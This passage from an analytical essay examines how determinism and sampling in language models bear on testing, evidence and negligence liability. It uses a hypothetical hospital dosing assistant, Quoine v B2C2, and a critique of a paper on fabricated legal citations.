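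They compare the share of attacks that succeed against one greedy answer with the share that succeed against at least one of eight sampled answers. These are four of their seven models:

| Model | One greedy answer | At least one of eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% |

The greedy test misses 25 of the 28 percentage points of risk (89%) for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, but only 20% of the risk for Phi-2. Joshi and colleagues conclude that greedy tests miss a larger share of the risk in stronger models.

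It is unclear how reliable these figures are, because some or all of them may not come from real runs. The caption to the results describes the pattern as appearing "in our simulations", and the paper calls another set of its results "simulated values".

The comparison also gives sampling eight chances to fail and greedy decoding only one. If 28% of attacks succeed at least once in eight samples, the success rate for a single sample could be anywhere from 3.5% to 28%. For Phi-2 the range is about 9% to 75%, which includes its greedy rate of 60%. The figures therefore don't establish that one sampled answer is riskier than one greedy answer.

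The conclusion about stronger models has even less support. The gap between the two columns is 25 or 26 points for Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek. The hidden share rises mainly because visible failures become rarer, and DeepSeek's total risk is the lowest in the table.

The basic point doesn't depend on the data, since Angell and colleagues found a similar pattern in real runs. But it matters less if customers also use greedy decoding, because a harmful answer with a 1% probability then won't appear for that exact request.

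Sampling during tests is useful even then, because it shows how close the model is to giving a different answer. Suppose greedy decoding gives the right dose, but 40% of sampled answers are wrong. A slightly different wording could easily make greedy decoding give a wrong dose. A greedy test would make this prescription look as safe as one the assistant gets right in 99,999 of 100,000 sampled runs.

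Joshi and colleagues also distinguish *bitwise* reproducibility from *distributional* reproducibility, in which individual outputs vary but the frequencies of different outputs stay the same. Distributional reproducibility is more useful for estimating risk, because a hospital can plan around a stable failure rate even if it cannot reproduce any particular error.

### What repeatable output makes possible

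#### Checking every input

If the hospital uses only 10,000 types of prescription, and the output for each never varies, 10,000 runs are a complete test. At one cent each, they cost $100. With sampling on, showing that each type fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses would take 300,000 clean runs per type by the rule of three, or 3 billion in all, at a cost of $30 million.

This works only if the set of inputs is closed. Nurses would need to choose the drug, dose and label from fixed lists, because an extra space or abbreviation makes a new input that nobody has checked. Hidden text is also part of the input, so a template that adds the date would make every prescription a new input each day.

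A hospital that had checked all 10,000 answers could store them in a table and stop using the model. Full checking is therefore most practical for the simplest jobs, where the hospital needs a language model least. It isn't possible for an assistant that reads doctors' notes or browses the web.

If a developer could have cheaply checked every output, failing to do so can count against it in court. In the example, a million uses at a 0.1% failure rate and $500,000 per overdose would cause an expected $500 million of harm. A developer who promised fixed outputs for a fixed list of prescriptions but didn't spend $100 to review them would have almost no defense under the Hand formula.

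#### Testing changes

Developers use *regression tests* to check whether a software change has broken something that used to work. They run the same inputs before and after the change and compare the results. Cooper and colleagues point out that such tests need identical outputs to distinguish real changes in behaviour from numerical noise. If 50 answers differ after an update, and the old version always gave the same output for each input, the update caused all 50 differences.

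An update can change the answers even if the seed stays the same, because with new weights the same random number can select a different token. In the example with 10,000 types, an update could fix the 10 bad types and make 10 others bad, so the hospital would need to repeat the full check after every update.

#### Replay as evidence

A patient who sues has to prove what caused the overdose. The best evidence of what the assistant returned is a record of its output, if the hospital kept one. Replaying the prescription can help show why the assistant returned that answer and which precaution would have prevented it.

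Investigators can learn from a replay even without the original seed. For example, they could run the recorded prescription 20 times with new draws. If the assistant returns 20 millilitres every time, they can be 95% confident that it fails on this input at least 86% of the time. The hospital then can't blame bad luck, but the patient also can't claim that a second run would have caught the error. If all 20 runs return 2 millilitres, the overdose was probably a rare random failure, and a second run very likely would have caught it. An error as rare as failure A would almost never reappear in a replay, so its absence doesn't show that the overdose never happened.

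With a deterministic system, investigators can also change one detail and see what happens. If they replace "2%" with "20 mg/mL" and the answer changes from 20 millilitres to 2, they have good evidence that the label caused the error.

The same experiment can mislead if the system samples its answers and investigators use only the original seed. Suppose the assistant has a 1-in-100,000 chance of error with either label, and the original seed happened to produce an error. Changing the label slightly moves the boundaries between tokens, so the same seed might now give the right answer. The label would then look like the cause even though it had nothing to do with the error. To avoid this, investigators should run each version with many seeds and compare the failure rates.

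An exact replay requires the same model version and computing environment as well as full records. Cooper and colleagues say that finance, healthcare and law need exact replays for audits. But in their tests with ordinary arithmetic, up to 25% of paired greedy runs on the same type of GPU produced different text because the server had grouped the requests differently. A hospital that wants to be able to replay a failure exactly has to prepare before anyone is hurt, by keeping full records and choosing a supplier that can preserve the old model version and run it in a deterministic mode.

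### Whether determinism makes harm foreseeable

A deterministic system can still fail in ways that are not legally foreseeable. The legal test is what a reasonable person would have anticipated. Because the system's output follows necessarily from its input, anyone with the software could have found the failure by running the input that causes it, but they would not have anticipated it without a reason to try that input.

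#### *Quoine v B2C2*

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a decision of the Singapore Court of Appeal, shows that a deterministic program can surprise the people who use it. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it, accounting for about 98% of the exchange's *market-making* (placing standing offers to buy and sell so that others can trade). On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its trading program, which then lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. Over the next six days, the exchange ran out of offers to trade ether for bitcoin.

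B2C2, another trading firm, had a program that calculated its prices from other traders' offers. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had realised that there might sometimes be too few offers for this to work. He gave the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for 1 ether, about 250 times the market rate, so that it could keep running.

On 19 April, the shortage of offers caused the exchange's software to classify two customers as no longer able to cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

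Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew or should have known this. Since no human at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, the court looked at what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. He had foreseen that offers might run out, but he thought trades at the fallback price were unlikely and hadn't considered what might force someone to accept it. The court said he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades.

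Every program involved ran as its programmers had written it. The surprise came from the state of the market, so this is a clear case of distributional unpredictability in a system with no sampling randomness.

The court was asking whether one party knew of another's mistake, not whether someone took reasonable care, so the case isn't a direct precedent for negligence. If the two customers had sued Quoine for carelessness, a court might well have found it foreseeable that prices would go wrong when the source of 98% of the market-making disappeared for six days. But some of the court's reasoning also applies to negligence. The court said that programmers "are not expected to be prophets", and that what matters is the type of mistake rather than its precise details. It also held that knowledge gained after the program was written counts. If a developer learns that its assistant misreads percentages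 and leaves it running, a court could count that knowledge too.

The court's method would be harder to apply to a language model. The court defined a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input, and added that such a program does "just what it was programmed to do". Both were true of B2C2's software. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article about the case's implications for AI, likewise describes deterministic algorithms as applying pre-programmed rules. But a language model with greedy decoding and fixed arithmetic is deterministic even though nobody wrote its rules. Boonen could explain why he chose 10 bitcoin, but no engineer chose to have the dosing assistant read 2% as 2 milligrams per millilitre, so asking what the programmer had in mind would reveal very little. A court would do better to ask what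 the developer knew about the gaps in its tests.

#### A calculated tipping point

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo et al., 2026) argues more directly from determinism to foreseeability. It discusses lawyers who file documents citing court cases that an AI system made up, as in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), where a brief cited six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The paper argues that a deterministic mechanism can make a model switch from sound legal analysis to fabrication at a calculable step, so fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk and people are wrong to dismiss it as random.

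Their calculation uses a drastically simplified model with greedy decoding and a single *attention head*, one of the many components that a real language model uses to combine information from earlier text. The model can produce only four kinds of content, and the researchers represent each as a list of three numbers:

| Content | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Facts of the case | (0.4, −0.3, 0) |
| Correct law | (0.8, 0, 0) |
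| Unsettled legal question | (−0.2, −0.2, 0) |
| Legal falsehood | (0.9, 0.5, 0) |

At each step, the model takes a weighted average of the content so far. For each of the four lists, it multiplies the average by the list, number by number, and adds up the products. It then chooses the content with the highest total. Starting from a prompt that mixes facts with an unsettled question, it produces two pieces of fact and six of correct law. The average is then about (0.590, −0.107, 0), which gives correct law a total of 0.472 and falsehood 0.477, and the model produces falsehoods from then on.

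The researchers chose the numbers by hand, and the result depends on them. As correct law accumulates, the average moves towards (0.8, 0, 0). At that point correct law scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and falsehood scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the model was bound to switch eventually. If the first number for falsehood were 0.7 instead of 0.9, falsehood would score 0.56 and the model would never switch. The calculation shows that such a tipping point is possible in a system of this kind. It doesn't show that one caused the false citations in *Mata*, and nobody can use it to predict when a real model will start inventing cases.

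Restrepo and colleagues acknowledge that the model is intentionally simplified and that their strongest legal conclusion rests on existing professional duties. Courts had already punished lawyers for false citations without any theory of tipping points. After *Mata*, a lawyer could foresee fabricated cases because earlier ones had made the news, even if every one of them had come from an unlucky random draw. Their practical advice that lawyers check every citation is still sound, because six correct citations in a row don't guarantee that the seventh is correct.

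Determinism is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for foreseeability. Failure A is random but foreseeable, because someone can measure its rate. B2C2's program was deterministic, but its programmer didn't foresee what it would do in a market without offers. Determinism matters more for breach, because it can make errors easier to find.

### Which controls work on which failures

A fixed seed and a lower temperature are attractive because they are only settings, but neither helps prevent failure B. The controls that do help require someone to think about how the hospital will use the assistant, or to monitor what happens when the hospital uses it.

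| Control | Failure A: a rare random error on familiar labels | Failure B: the same error on every percentage label |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed | Doesn't lower the average risk, but makes errors repeatable, so testers can find and replay them | No effect |
| Lower temperature | Makes the error rarer, and greedy decoding prevents it, because the right answer is far ahead | No help, because the wrong answer is far ahead |
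| Repeated sampling | Measures the failure rate in testing and catches almost all errors in use, if each run has a new seed | No help, because every run gives the same wrong answer |
| Tests under shifted conditions | Little help, because the error occurs on ordinary prescriptions | Finds the error in one run, if someone includes a percentage label |
| Limits on use | Little help, unless the hospital stops using the assistant for dosing | Prevents the error, if the software rejects units that nobody has tested |
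| Monitoring | Shows whether the rate is rising, but each error looks like an isolated accident | Can reveal the pattern after a few overdoses, in time to prevent the rest |
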